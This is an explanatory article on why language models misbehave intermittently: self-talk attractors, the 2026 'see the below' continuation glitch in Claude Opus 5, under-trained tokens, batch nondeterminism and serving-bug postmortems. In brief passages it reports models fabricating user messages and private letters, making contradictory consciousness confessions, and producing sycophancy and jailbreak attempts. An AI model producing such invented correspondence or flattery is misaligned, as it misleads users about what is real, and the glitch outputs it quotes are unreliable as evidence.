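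Researchers can isolate this drift by letting two copies of a model talk to each other without a human in the conversation. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 and described the result in the model's system card of May 2025. When given little instruction, the copies discussed consciousness and their own existence in 90 to 100% of conversations, and often moved on to thanking each other, using spiritual language and falling silent. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends towards from many different starting points. The model also reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of test conversations where it had a definite task.

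Different models have different attractors. In a later experiment, researchers had pairs of identical models talk to each other for 30 turns. The system prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant", and each conversation began with one of five open-ended messages, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." The copies of GPT-5.2 drifted towards designing things. They wrote frameworks and templates, then kept revising them through numbered versions. Grok's copies went from concrete topics to incoherent mystical text. Each model's theme was much the same across the five openings.

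The researchers also tried to steer GPT-5.2 away from its theme. When they asked for a conversation about climbing, it began normally, with questions about bouldering and technique, but ended with the two copies repeating the same sentence about gym grades to each other. Next they wrote a system prompt with nine prohibitions, including bans on protocols, version numbers, code and decision trees. With the open-ended opening, the copies talked for a while about days that feel alike, but by turn 22 they had built a branching decision procedure. Prohibiting something evidently does little when every turn adds more text of the forbidden kind. The conversation stayed on its subject only when the researchers combined the prohibitions with the climbing topic. It did so in all three runs, though the copies still analysed a slip from the wall the way an engineer analyses a failed component.

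Training seems to determine which theme a conversation settles into, while the accumulating text moves the conversation towards it. The same researchers looked at OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish versions saved during training. The finished models had no single theme, but the stage of training made a clear difference. At one late point in supervised fine-tuning, all the test conversations had collapsed into two replies repeated word for word. Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics and gene editing, but at a later stage four of the five conversations became meditative exchanges of a few words and a leaf emoji. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just five conversations per version and they were sorted by eye.

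A conversation between two copies of a model also differs from one between a model and a person, who may get bored, change the subject or leave. When one copy of Grok played a user who needed help with a spreadsheet, the conversation still drifted, ending in messages in capitals about fantasy football and video-game bosses, but the mysticism was gone. The theme a model drifts towards when it talks to itself is therefore a poor guide to what its users will see, even if the tendency to drift is real.

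### A message that seems unfinished

In late July 2026, users of the newly released Claude Opus 5 found that certain nearly empty messages made it behave strangely. The best-known was "see the below —", with nothing below. Sometimes Claude pointed out that nothing had arrived, but other times it produced a short story, what looked like someone's request for help, or a confession about its own nature. Reports appeared on X on the night of 27 July and spread to Reddit and other forums over the next few days. The glitch also affected Opus 4.8, and the blogger TheZvi reports it in another Anthropic model, Fable 5, in *AI #179 Part 2*.

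The most systematic test appears in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, a post on the hobby blog Austin’s Nerdy Things. The blogger had Claude itself run the experiments and draft the analysis, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a reviewer. This arrangement is unusual, but the raw responses are public. The experiments used the API, the interface through which programmers send text to a model, to send various short strings with no system prompt. Many of the strings come from Markdown, a notation for formatting text in which `##` opens a heading and `---` draws a dividing line.

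| Whole message | Mean length of reply, in tokens | Did the blog count it as a trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 | yes |
| ten dashes | 1,399 | yes |
| `---` | 1,326 | yes |
| `___` | 666 | yes |
| `===` | 464 | yes |
| `***` | 254 | yes |
| `<hr>`, `...`, `1.`, `>` and similar | 84 to 223 | no |
| `--` | 96 | no |
| `hi` | 34 | no |

According to the blog, valid Markdown sets off the glitch, but `<hr>`, the HTML tag for the same dividing line, does not. This rule doesn't quite fit the table. A lone `>` is valid Markdown for a quotation and `1.` for a list, yet neither was a trigger, while `===` was one despite having no special meaning on its own. The triggers would be better described as strings that usually appear between sections of a document or at the head of one. The sweep was also small, at 72 calls, and ten identical messages of `---` drew replies of between 17 and 4,867 tokens.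 The gap between 254 tokens for `***` and 223 for the highest of any non-trigger may therefore be due to chance.

The leading explanation is that the model treats the message as an unfinished document and continues it. Base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to take turns in a conversation, do this with any text. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post about the glitch, describes an initial suspicion that Claude was revealing other people's prompts, but comes to favour the explanation that it was acting like a base model and filling in the rest of the user's message. The post also notes that Claude consistently attributed the strange text to the user when asked about it afterwards.

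Austin's Nerdy Things tested whether hidden formatting was leaking out of the serving system, since some replies began in the middle of a word. The test message was the first two lines of a blog file, ending with the word "post". Several replies began with "_id" or "_title", turning the user's last word into "post_id" or "post_title". A fixed piece of leaked formatting couldn't have produced continuations that depended on the last characters the user typed. The model continued a broken word only when the text around it looked like part of a document. When the message was "The quick brown fo", all 12 replies said that it seemed to have been cut off.

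This suggests a simple way to think about the huge variation in length. For a message $x$, let $q(x)$ be the probability that the model continues it as a document. The distribution of replies $y$ is then a mixture:

$$P(y \mid x) = q(x)\,P_{\text{document}}(y \mid x) + \big(1 - q(x)\big)\,P_{\text{chat}}(y \mid x)$$

Short replies come from the second part and five-thousand-token stories from the first, so an average length describes neither. Anything that indicates to the model that it is in a conversation should lower $q$. On Anthropic's API, sending `---` with no system prompt produced documents in 7 to 10 of 12 replies, depending on the run. Adding one line saying that Claude was chatting with a user through a messaging interface reduced this to 0 of 24. "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, at 9 of 12, but the count fell to 1 of 12 when the experimenters also let the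 model reason before answering.

People got strange replies to "see the below —" in Claude's own web app, which has a long system prompt, although the blog concludes that ordinary chatbots are safe from the glitch. Finding no documents in 24 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%, and a system prompt that stops one ending may not stop another. Reports from the web app also varied. One commenter on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* got the odd behaviour about 70% of the time, while another never got it in more than 30 attempts.

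### One user's research in the replies

Nicholls's *What Claude saw below* shows what happens when stored memory is combined with an input of this kind. Nicholls, a doctoral student in social psychology who studies delusions associated with chatbots, used a Claude account with saved memory to generate several hundred replies. The second reply was a short biography of Nicholls's late father, a critic of science fiction, though Nicholls recalled telling Claude only his name and profession. Later replies included a rejection letter from *The Lancet Psychiatry* for a study Nicholls never ran, and a message in Nicholls's name whose narrator had been awake for 31 hours and had come to believe that a paper about delusions was diagnosing its author.

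Delusion was by far the most common theme, followed by AI consciousness. Nicholls attributes this mainly to the saved memories, which were full of research on these topics, and adds that post-training may have made Claude quick to see signs of mental illness. The memories certainly explain the names and the projects. They also explain why the fake messages from Nicholls didn't sound like Nicholls, since Claude would have been working from summaries of past conversations rather than the user's own sentences.

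The memories may not account for the whole theme, though the evidence is informal. One commenter on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* used Opus 5 through an outside API service, where the model would have had no memories of them. It still wrote a message from an imaginary user who had stopped taking lithium and felt like one of the most important people alive. The commenter said variations on this were quite common. Other commenters reported sycophancy, jailbreak attempts and a manifesto for a "Spiral Superintelligence Protocol", but didn't say whether Claude had any memories of them. One participant suspected that people were posting only the disturbing replies. Another had mostly typed "see the transcript below", which may have steered the model towards troubled conversations. Counting how often the theme appears across all replies, with memory on and off, would show how much of it came from the memories.

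The bare Markdown strings brought out a quite different theme. Austin's Nerdy Things collected 160 early replies, and 8.75% of them mentioned cartographers or cartography in their first line. When the message was the unfinished title "# The Cartographer of", 10 of the 12 replies completed it with a word from a predefined list of words for absence, such as "Vanished" or "Silence". Replies to "The Librarian of" did so in 13 of 24 cases, replies to "The Blacksmith of" in 4 of 24, and replies to "The Cobbler of" in none. Because the messages contained so little, these preferences must come largely from the weights, and ordinary questions would seldom reveal them.

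Many readers thought the confessions showed what Claude is really like. Nicholls collected dozens of claims to be conscious, but the same opening also produced a poem in which Claude described itself as an empty room. Such contradictions make any single confession poor evidence. TheZvi also warns that these prompts steer the model towards certain kinds of answer. He quotes an observer who replied that the pattern is still anomalous, because other Claude models don't complete such messages with so much distress. That claim about rates could be right, but the people making it were comparing impressions and screenshots.

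### Did Claude leak other people's messages?

Some of the replies looked like private correspondence, including letters to "Dario and Amanda", apparently Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its researcher Amanda Askell. In *Exploring the "Dario and Amanda" Prompt*, Armbruster considered whether Opus 5 had leaked Anthropic employees' chat logs, but thought it had almost certainly invented the correspondence.

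Nicholls agrees, for good reasons. The supposed users wrote with Claude's verbal habits, such as "load-bearing" and "genuinely". The replies to Nicholls contained details of Nicholls's life, which can't have come from a stranger's chat. And a model trained on many user messages can write a convincing new one without copying any of them.

These arguments are strongest against the idea that Claude was passing messages between live users. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that it occasionally recited a real message from its training data, since a few recited passages could be mixed in with hundreds of invented ones. Repetition is a partial test, because memorised text tends to reappear word for word. The story "The Cartographer's Confession" appeared repeatedly under the same title but never with identical text, so at least that story seems to be invented. Only Anthropic can search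 the training data for the letters.

Anthropic had made no public comment when Nicholls wrote. Commenters on *What Claude Saw Below*, a forum copy of the essay, had mentioned no official explanation as of 26 August 2026, and none seems to have appeared since. From 2 August Nicholls could no longer reliably trigger the glitch in Opus 5, possibly because Anthropic had changed something. Continuation is the best explanation available, but it doesn't explain why these models lose track of whose turn it is when other models mostly don't.

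### Tokens that the model never learned

An older kind of glitch comes from a single token. It arises in four steps:

1. Developers build the vocabulary first, by running a program over a sample of text that turns frequent strings of characters into tokens.
2. They then train the model, often on different or more heavily filtered text. A string that was common in the sample may hardly occur there.
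3. The network represents each token by a list of numbers, its vector, which starts out random. If the token never occurs, training never gives its vector a useful meaning.
4. Somebody types the string, and the network has to work from a vector that means nothing to it.

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins brought such tokens to wide attention in February 2023. While grouping the token vectors of older GPT models, they found odd strings near the centre of the set, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat the strings, it evaded the request, insulted them or produced another word, which for " SolidGoldMagikarp" was "distribute". The most likely reason is that the username was common in the text used to build the vocabulary, because of a forum where people count upwards together, but rare in the training text.

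In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo turned the search for these tokens into a routine. Their method relies on traces that neglect leaves in the weights. In many models, training shrinks every weight slightly at each step, a practice called weight decay. The input vector $e$ of a token that never occurs gets no other update, so each step simply does

$$e \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,e$$

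where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. If $\eta\lambda$ is 0.00001, the vector has lost 95% of its length after 300,000 steps.

The vectors that the model uses to choose its output show a different trace. The score of token $i$ is $u_i = w_i \cdot h$, where $h$ is the network's internal state and $w_i$ is the token's output vector. With the usual training objective, one step changes $w_i$ by

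$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,(p_i - y_i)\,h$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave the token and $y_i$ is 1 if the token really came next and 0 if it did not. For an unused token $y_i$ is always 0, so every step pushes $w_i$ away from the current state. All the unused tokens get pushed in similar directions, and their output vectors end up looking alike.

Land and Bartolo first set aside the tokens that a user can't produce by typing. They rank the rest by signs of under-training, which are short input vectors in some models and output vectors close to those of known unused tokens in others. Then they prompt the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2%, and count a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability above 1%. Across the models they tested, typically between 5% and 50% of these tokens failed, which is 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

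Newer models also have this problem. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, users noticed that many of the longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary were phrases from spam and pornography sites. In 2025 Lennart Finke examined gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights, and found more than 900 tokens that had probably never appeared in its training data, judging by how short their vectors were. For models with unpublished weights, such as Claude Opus 5, only the developer can run the full scan. Outsiders who know the vocabulary can still ask the model to repeat each token.

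A scan for under-trained tokens would not have found the "see the below" glitch. Several different strings triggered it, including dashes and hash signs, which are among the most common tokens on the web. A better test would be to send every token in the vocabulary as a complete message and flag unusually long replies. With 200,000 tokens and ten replies to each, this would take two million calls, which a large developer could easily afford.

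Even that test would miss triggers that combine several ordinary parts. Austin's Nerdy Things found that Anthropic's API refused all 12 requests to continue "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of". It refused none when the experimenters removed the number or replaced the cartographer with a blacksmith, and only one when they changed "Maintenance" to "Survey". Nobody knows why, and there are far too many such combinations to test them all.

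## How serving software makes faults intermittent

Two people can send the same text to the same model and get different answers even at temperature zero, where sampling adds no randomness. The difference then comes from the serving system, and neither person can see how it processed their request.

### What happens to a request

Between the user's message and the reply, a request goes through roughly these steps:

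1. A load balancer sends the request to one of many servers. These may not be alike. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company runs Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, with separate groups of servers for short and long inputs.
2. The server adds the request to a batch with whatever other users have sent. Requests join and leave between one token and the next, so the size of the batch keeps changing.
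3. The chips process the whole prompt, which engineers call prefill, and produce a score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Software discards the least likely tokens and samples one of the rest.
5. The server does the same for each further token, a stage called decoding, until the reply is complete.

A fault at any of these steps can affect only some requests. Even without a fault, batching can change an answer because of the way computers add.

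### Why the order of addition matters

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. It then computes 1230 + 23.4 as 1250, because the exact answer, 1253.4, doesn't fit. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, uses this sum to explain rounding. Subtracting 1230 again shows why order matters:

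$$(1230 + 23.4) - 1230 = 1250 - 1230 = 20$$

$$(1230 - 1230) + 23.4 = 0 + 23.4 = 23.4$$

Real chips usually keep more digits than this, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token. In an extreme example, Horace He took four numbers between 0.0000000001 and 1, along with their negatives, and added all eight in 10,000 random orders. The true total is zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

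The order of addition changes when the batch size changes. Many engineers believed that it varied because a chip's processors work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times. He argues that this is the wrong explanation for language models, because the operations they use to produce text normally add in a fixed order for a given batch size. When he repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

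*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chip that has two processors and must add four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, for each request. If there is only one request, the fastest method is to have each processor add two of the numbers and then combine the results, which gives $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If there are four requests, each processor can take two of them and add each request's numbers from left to right, which gives $((a+b)+c)+d$. The two sums are equal in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their last digits differ.

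In this example, only the number of other requests matters, not their content. But many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. *DiFR* (2025) notes that when these experts have limited capacity, the text in other people's requests can affect which experts process each token. That could change the scores by much more than a rounding error.

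### From a rounding error to a different answer

At temperature zero the software takes the token with the highest score. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the two highest scores, and let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be the small shifts that a different batch size causes. The second token overtakes the first if

$$\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1 > u_1 - u_2$$

Such a switch is rare because the gap between the top two tokens' scores is usually much bigger than the rounding errors. But a reply contains many tokens, and every token after a switch depends on it. If each token has a one in 1,000 chance of switching, a reply of 1,000 tokens has only a 37% chance of coming out the same. Above temperature zero, replies can differ even with a fixed random seed. The software picks each token by comparing a random number with the boundaries between the tokens' probabilities, and a slight shift in a boundary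 can make the same random number select a different token.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again with batching at six requests per second. The two replies to each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most had almost no further run of matching tokens.

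In the best-known experiment, Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model gave 80 different answers. The most common appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

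Both continuations are true, which is typical, because rounding only changes the choice between tokens to which the model gave nearly equal probability, so it can't produce a fixation by itself. But if "goblin" and "problem" are nearly tied in some sentence, rounding can make the model write "goblin" for one user and "problem" for the next. A developer who repeats a user's prompt once at temperature zero and sees nothing odd therefore has little evidence that the fault is absent.

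### Making answers repeatable

To fix this, Horace He made the computation batch-invariant, so that a request gets the same result whatever the batch size. He replaced the three kinds of operation in the model that involve long sums (matrix multiplication, attention and a normalisation step) with versions that always add in the same order. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical.

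Batch invariance made serving slower. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, the popular serving program vLLM took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another widely used serving program, adopted the approach within the month.

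Research in 2026 has mostly tried to reduce this slowdown. Gond and colleagues found that if one request in a batch of 11 needed a repeatable answer, SGLang had to use the slower code for the whole batch, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second. Their alternative generates text at full speed, recomputes recent tokens in a batch of fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. More than half of requests never had to go back. Zhao, Yang and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad the decoding batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant. This produced 15 to 324% more output than batch-invariant code, but answers are guaranteed to be repeatable only with the same hardware, software and number format.

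*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) makes batch invariance a condition for accepting GPU code that language models write. Code can easily break this rule. In one of the paper's examples, the code looks correct, but the batch size helps determine how many pieces a long sum is split into.

Batch size is only one of the things that vary. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang by computing the same token scores in two ways and checking whether every bit agreed. With FlashAttention 3, a common attention program, both modes passed every test on Llama-3.1-8B but failed in every category on Gemma3-4B. The table gives the number of matching comparisons for Gemma.

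| What differed between the two computations | vLLM, default | vLLM, batch-invariant | SGLang, default | SGLang, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and order of the batch | 70 of 296 | 193 of 296 | 81 of 296 | 206 of 296 |
| How the server divided up the prompt | 0 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 42 of 90 | 70 of 90 |
| Whether the server read the text as a prompt or generated it token by token | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
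| Whether the server reused stored results from an earlier request | 3 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

A mismatch in the last bit often leaves the chosen token unchanged, and Qin and colleagues don't regard every mismatch as a bug. They give a formal proof that their own serving program is repeatable, and it matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It was slower than both the default modes and SGLang's deterministic mode.

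They also point out that a repeatable system may return the same incorrect scores every time. Repeatability would still help anyone investigating a strange answer, because they could reproduce it. However, commercial services seldom offer it. Gond and colleagues found in January 2026 that companies used deterministic serving largely for debugging and verification.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Rounding makes the output of even correct systems vary, but faults in serving software can do much more damage and be just as hard to reproduce. Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 is the most detailed public account of such faults. In early August, Claude users began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, but when they persisted it investigated and found three separate faults that overlapped in time.

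One was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version that would accept a million tokens of input. At first, only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to these servers. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent them many more short requests, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic does not explain why those servers gave worse answers.

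The share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A customer who used Google's platform to check a complaint would almost certainly have found nothing.

Anthropic's routing is also "sticky", meaning that the server that handles a user's first request will probably handle the follow-up messages too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of messages go to a bad server and each user sends 20. If the load balancer picked a server at random for each message, about 18% of users would get at least one bad answer, but fewer than 2% would get more than one. If it always kept a user on the same server, 1% of users would get 20 bad answers and everyone else would get none. In both cases, 1% of all answers are bad. Stickiness explains how some users could be sure that Claude had broken while others, asking similar questions, saw nothing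 wrong.

A second fault corrupted the output directly. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPUs, which are chips made by Google. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The problem lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4. Its dates match a status notice that the blogger Simon Willison quoted at the time. In the notice, Anthropic blamed a new version of its serving software for 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1.

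### The token that disappeared

The remaining fault was in token selection and had a longer history. After computing the probabilities, Claude's serving software keeps only the most likely tokens, enough to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability, and draws from those. This avoids nonsense, but the software must rank the tokens, and their probabilities are spread over many chips.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. The 32-bit format can distinguish probabilities such as 0.4400 and 0.4403, which round to the same number in 16 bits. Two parts of the software could therefore pick different tokens as the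 most probable, and the token that was actually most probable could be dropped. Anthropic added a workaround.

The company deployed a rewrite in late August 2025 (it gives both the 25th and the 26th as the date) that dealt with the precision mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a bug in approximate top-k, the method the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

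The effect of losing the top token depends on how probable that token was. In the textbook example, "So long and thanks for" continues with "all" at a probability of 0.44 and "the" at 0.33. If "all" is lost, the probability of "the" rises to 0.33 / 0.56, or 0.59, and the sentence becomes odd but readable. But if a model writing code gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.995 and the bracket is lost, the software has to choose among tokens that together had a probability of 0.005, and nearly all of them would break the program.

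Since batch size varies with traffic, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had debugging tools on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and later found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method of ranking tokens, which was only slightly slower.

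### Why the tests did not catch them

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers, and a trial release to a small group. None of these caught the faults in time. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If it writes a wrong word and then corrects itself, the mistake doesn't affect its score on a benchmark that grades only the final answer.

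The scores were also noisy. On a benchmark of 500 questions where a model gets 80% right, chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points from one set of questions to another. If 0.8% of requests go to bad servers, about four of the 500 questions are affected. Even if the model failed all four, the score would fall by at most 0.8 points, too little to notice. A benchmark can detect a routing error only if its questions go through the same load balancer as users' messages. Anthropic has since promised to run its quality tests continuously on the live system.

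Privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because engineers couldn't freely read conversations that users had not reported. Each fault had different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine.

This is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders can't check the percentages. The explanation of the token-selection bug is better supported than the rest, because Anthropic published code that reproduces the compiler's behaviour and reported the fault to the engineers who developed the method.

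### Wrong numbers at OpenAI

An earlier incident at OpenAI also involved token selection. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to give some users nonsense, which OpenAI traced to an optimisation it had introduced that day. A language model handles tokens as numbers. In certain hardware configurations, GPU code returned incorrect results, so the step that chooses those numbers picked slightly wrong ones.

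A slightly wrong number can produce a completely wrong word because tokens with adjacent numbers may have unrelated meanings. OpenAI's explanation is only a few sentences long and doesn't give the share of users affected, but it accounts for the symptoms well. The text was garbled whatever the subject, and the garbling stopped when OpenAI replaced the code.

In a subtler example, OpenAI investigated complaints that the quality of Codex was declining and described the results in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*. According to johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the investigation was published on 31 October 2025 and found no single large cause. One of the smaller problems was a bug in constrained sampling, which allows only tokens that fit a required format. The bug led to sequences of tokens unlike those the model normally processed. This serving fault acted like a strange input from a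 user, so what the model did next would have depended on its weights as well.

### A case that only looked like a serving fault

In March and April 2026, Claude Code users again complained of problems that seemed to come and go. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the problems to three changes in the product. The company says it immediately confirmed that model serving was unaffected.

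On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses made the program appear frozen. On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Users saw it become forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, after weeks of testing had shown no harm, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words. Broader tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line.

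These changes reached different users at different times, and together they looked like a general, erratic decline. The deletion bug was particularly hard to find because it affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions engineers used for testing. Confirming the cause took more than a week. Users would find it hard to tell this kind of bug from a faulty server, because in both cases the conversation goes wrong and stays wrong while a new one works.

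### Telling a serving fault from a learned habit

The useful comparison is between routes and prompts. Let $r$ stand for the route that a request takes, including the server, its hardware and the batch at that moment. The elicitation probability of a prompt $x$ is an average over routes:

$$p(x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, p(x, r)$$

A serving fault makes $p(x,r)$ vary across routes for the same prompt, while a learned habit makes it vary across prompts on the same route. A developer can test this by sending one prompt many times over several routes, then many prompts over one route. An outsider can do part of this test by trying the same prompt on different cloud platforms and on different days. However, every pattern in the results has at least one other possible explanation.

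| The fault depends on | This suggests | It can mislead when |
|---|---|---|
| the hardware or cloud platform | a serving fault | platforms add different system prompts or offer different versions of the model |
| the date, with the same model | a serving fault | the developer has changed a prompt or a default setting, as in Claude Code in 2026 |
| the conversation, so that a new one works | a serving fault with sticky routing | the earlier text is keeping a theme going |
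| the subject or wording | a learned habit | long inputs go to separate servers, or the fault does more damage to code than to ordinary prose |
| the model version, on every platform | a learned habit | the new version came with new serving software |

ChatGPT's overuse of goblin metaphors looks like a learned habit. Shrivastava reports in *OpenAI fixes ChatGPT bug that made it overuse goblin and gremlin metaphors* that the habit was linked to a personality setting and grew more common over successive models, and that OpenAI described it as a matter of style rather than a functional bug. There is no obvious reason why a serving fault would have affected users who chose a nerdy personality more than others.

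The text itself also gives clues to the cause. The serving faults at Anthropic and OpenAI produced stray foreign characters, broken code and meaningless sentences, but no recurring subject. This is expected, because a misplaced token has no connection with the topic, whereas the model has to plan a sentence around a goblin to use it in a well-formed metaphor. However, only a few incidents have been published, and a bug that always substituted the same wrong token could make one word recur, though usually in places where it made no sense.

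The two kinds of cause can also occur in sequence. If a faulty server inserts a stray token, that token becomes part of the input, and a correctly working model may build the rest of its answer around it. A reader would then see a fluent reply on a strange subject and reasonably blame the model's training.

A developer can often tell whether an odd token came from the model's weights or the serving system by recomputing the probabilities with slower software that it trusts. Anthropic's faulty ranking code, for example, gave correct results on ordinary processors. If the trusted version gives the token a probability of 5%, the weights are enough to explain it. If it gives one in a billion and the token has appeared repeatedly, the serving system probably caused it. The calculation is valid only if the developer has the exact text that the model received, including the system prompt, any stored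 memories and every earlier turn.

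## What it takes to reproduce a reported glitch

People who read about a strange reply often type the same question, get an ordinary answer and conclude that the report was wrong. This test usually shows very little, because a few retries can't rule out a rare behaviour and their input may not have matched the original. How much it shows also depends on what they were trying to reproduce.

### Three standards

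An exact repeat reproduces the reported text token for token. It requires the same weights, complete input, settings and random seed, and serving software that computes the same scores whatever the batch size. It shows only that this system produces this text from this input. This helps engineers, who can rerun a fault while changing one thing at a time. But an exact repeat doesn't show how common the fault is. With a fixed seed, a repeatable system returns the same reply on every run, even if it is a one-in-a-million reply, so ten runs provide only one sample.

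A rate replication reproduces the same behaviour at a similar rate in fresh samples under the same conditions. The wording can differ, so an answer about oven goblins and one about tax goblins both count. Claims about how likely a prompt is to elicit the behaviour need this kind of replication. Claims about prevalence need it too, and their prompts must also be a fair sample of real use.

A fault generalises when the same behaviour appears in another model version, product or setting. This is evidence of how far the fault extends, and sometimes of its cause. The goblins appeared in several successive OpenAI models and in both ChatGPT and Codex, so a single faulty prompt is unlikely to have produced them all. A failure to generalise is only weak evidence against the original report, since the developer may have fixed the fault in the meantime. After ChatGPT produced nonsense replies in February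 2024, Jacob Roach of Digital Trends couldn't reproduce them, but OpenAI had already acknowledged the problem.

For a rate replication, somebody has to decide what counts as similar. Suppose two people see the behaviour at rates $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ in $n_1$ and $n_2$ tries, and $\hat p$ is the rate in all their tries together. If the underlying rate is the same for both, the difference between their results has a standard error of about

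$$\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

and a difference of more than two standard errors is hard to put down to chance. If one person gets 12 in 20 and the other gets 8 in 20, the standard error is 0.16 and the difference of 0.20 is unremarkable. If the second person gets 1 in 20, the difference is nearly four standard errors, and the two were probably not testing the same thing.

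### How many tries are enough

If each fresh response shows a behaviour with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ responses miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the behaviour occurs in 1% of tries, three tries will miss it 97% of the time, and 100 tries will miss it 37% of the time. A tester needs 299 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

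| Rate per response | Chance of seeing it in 3 tries | In 30 tries | In 100 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 96% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 3% | 26% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% | 10% | 2,995 |

The same formula can be turned round to interpret a test that found nothing. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with $n$ misses is the one at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

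$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a glitch never appears in 300 tries, its rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If it never appears in 30, its rate is below about 10%. With three tries, the approximation gives a useless 100%, and the exact bound, $1-0.05^{1/3}$, is 63%.

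The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, $n$ misses in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

The formula can also rule out bad luck as the explanation. For example, one person reported a 70% success rate with the "see the below" message, while another had 30 or more misses in a row. At a 70% rate, the probability of that many misses is no more than about two in ten million billion. If both reports are accurate, the two people's conditions differed in some way.

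### ChatGPT's referrals to journalists

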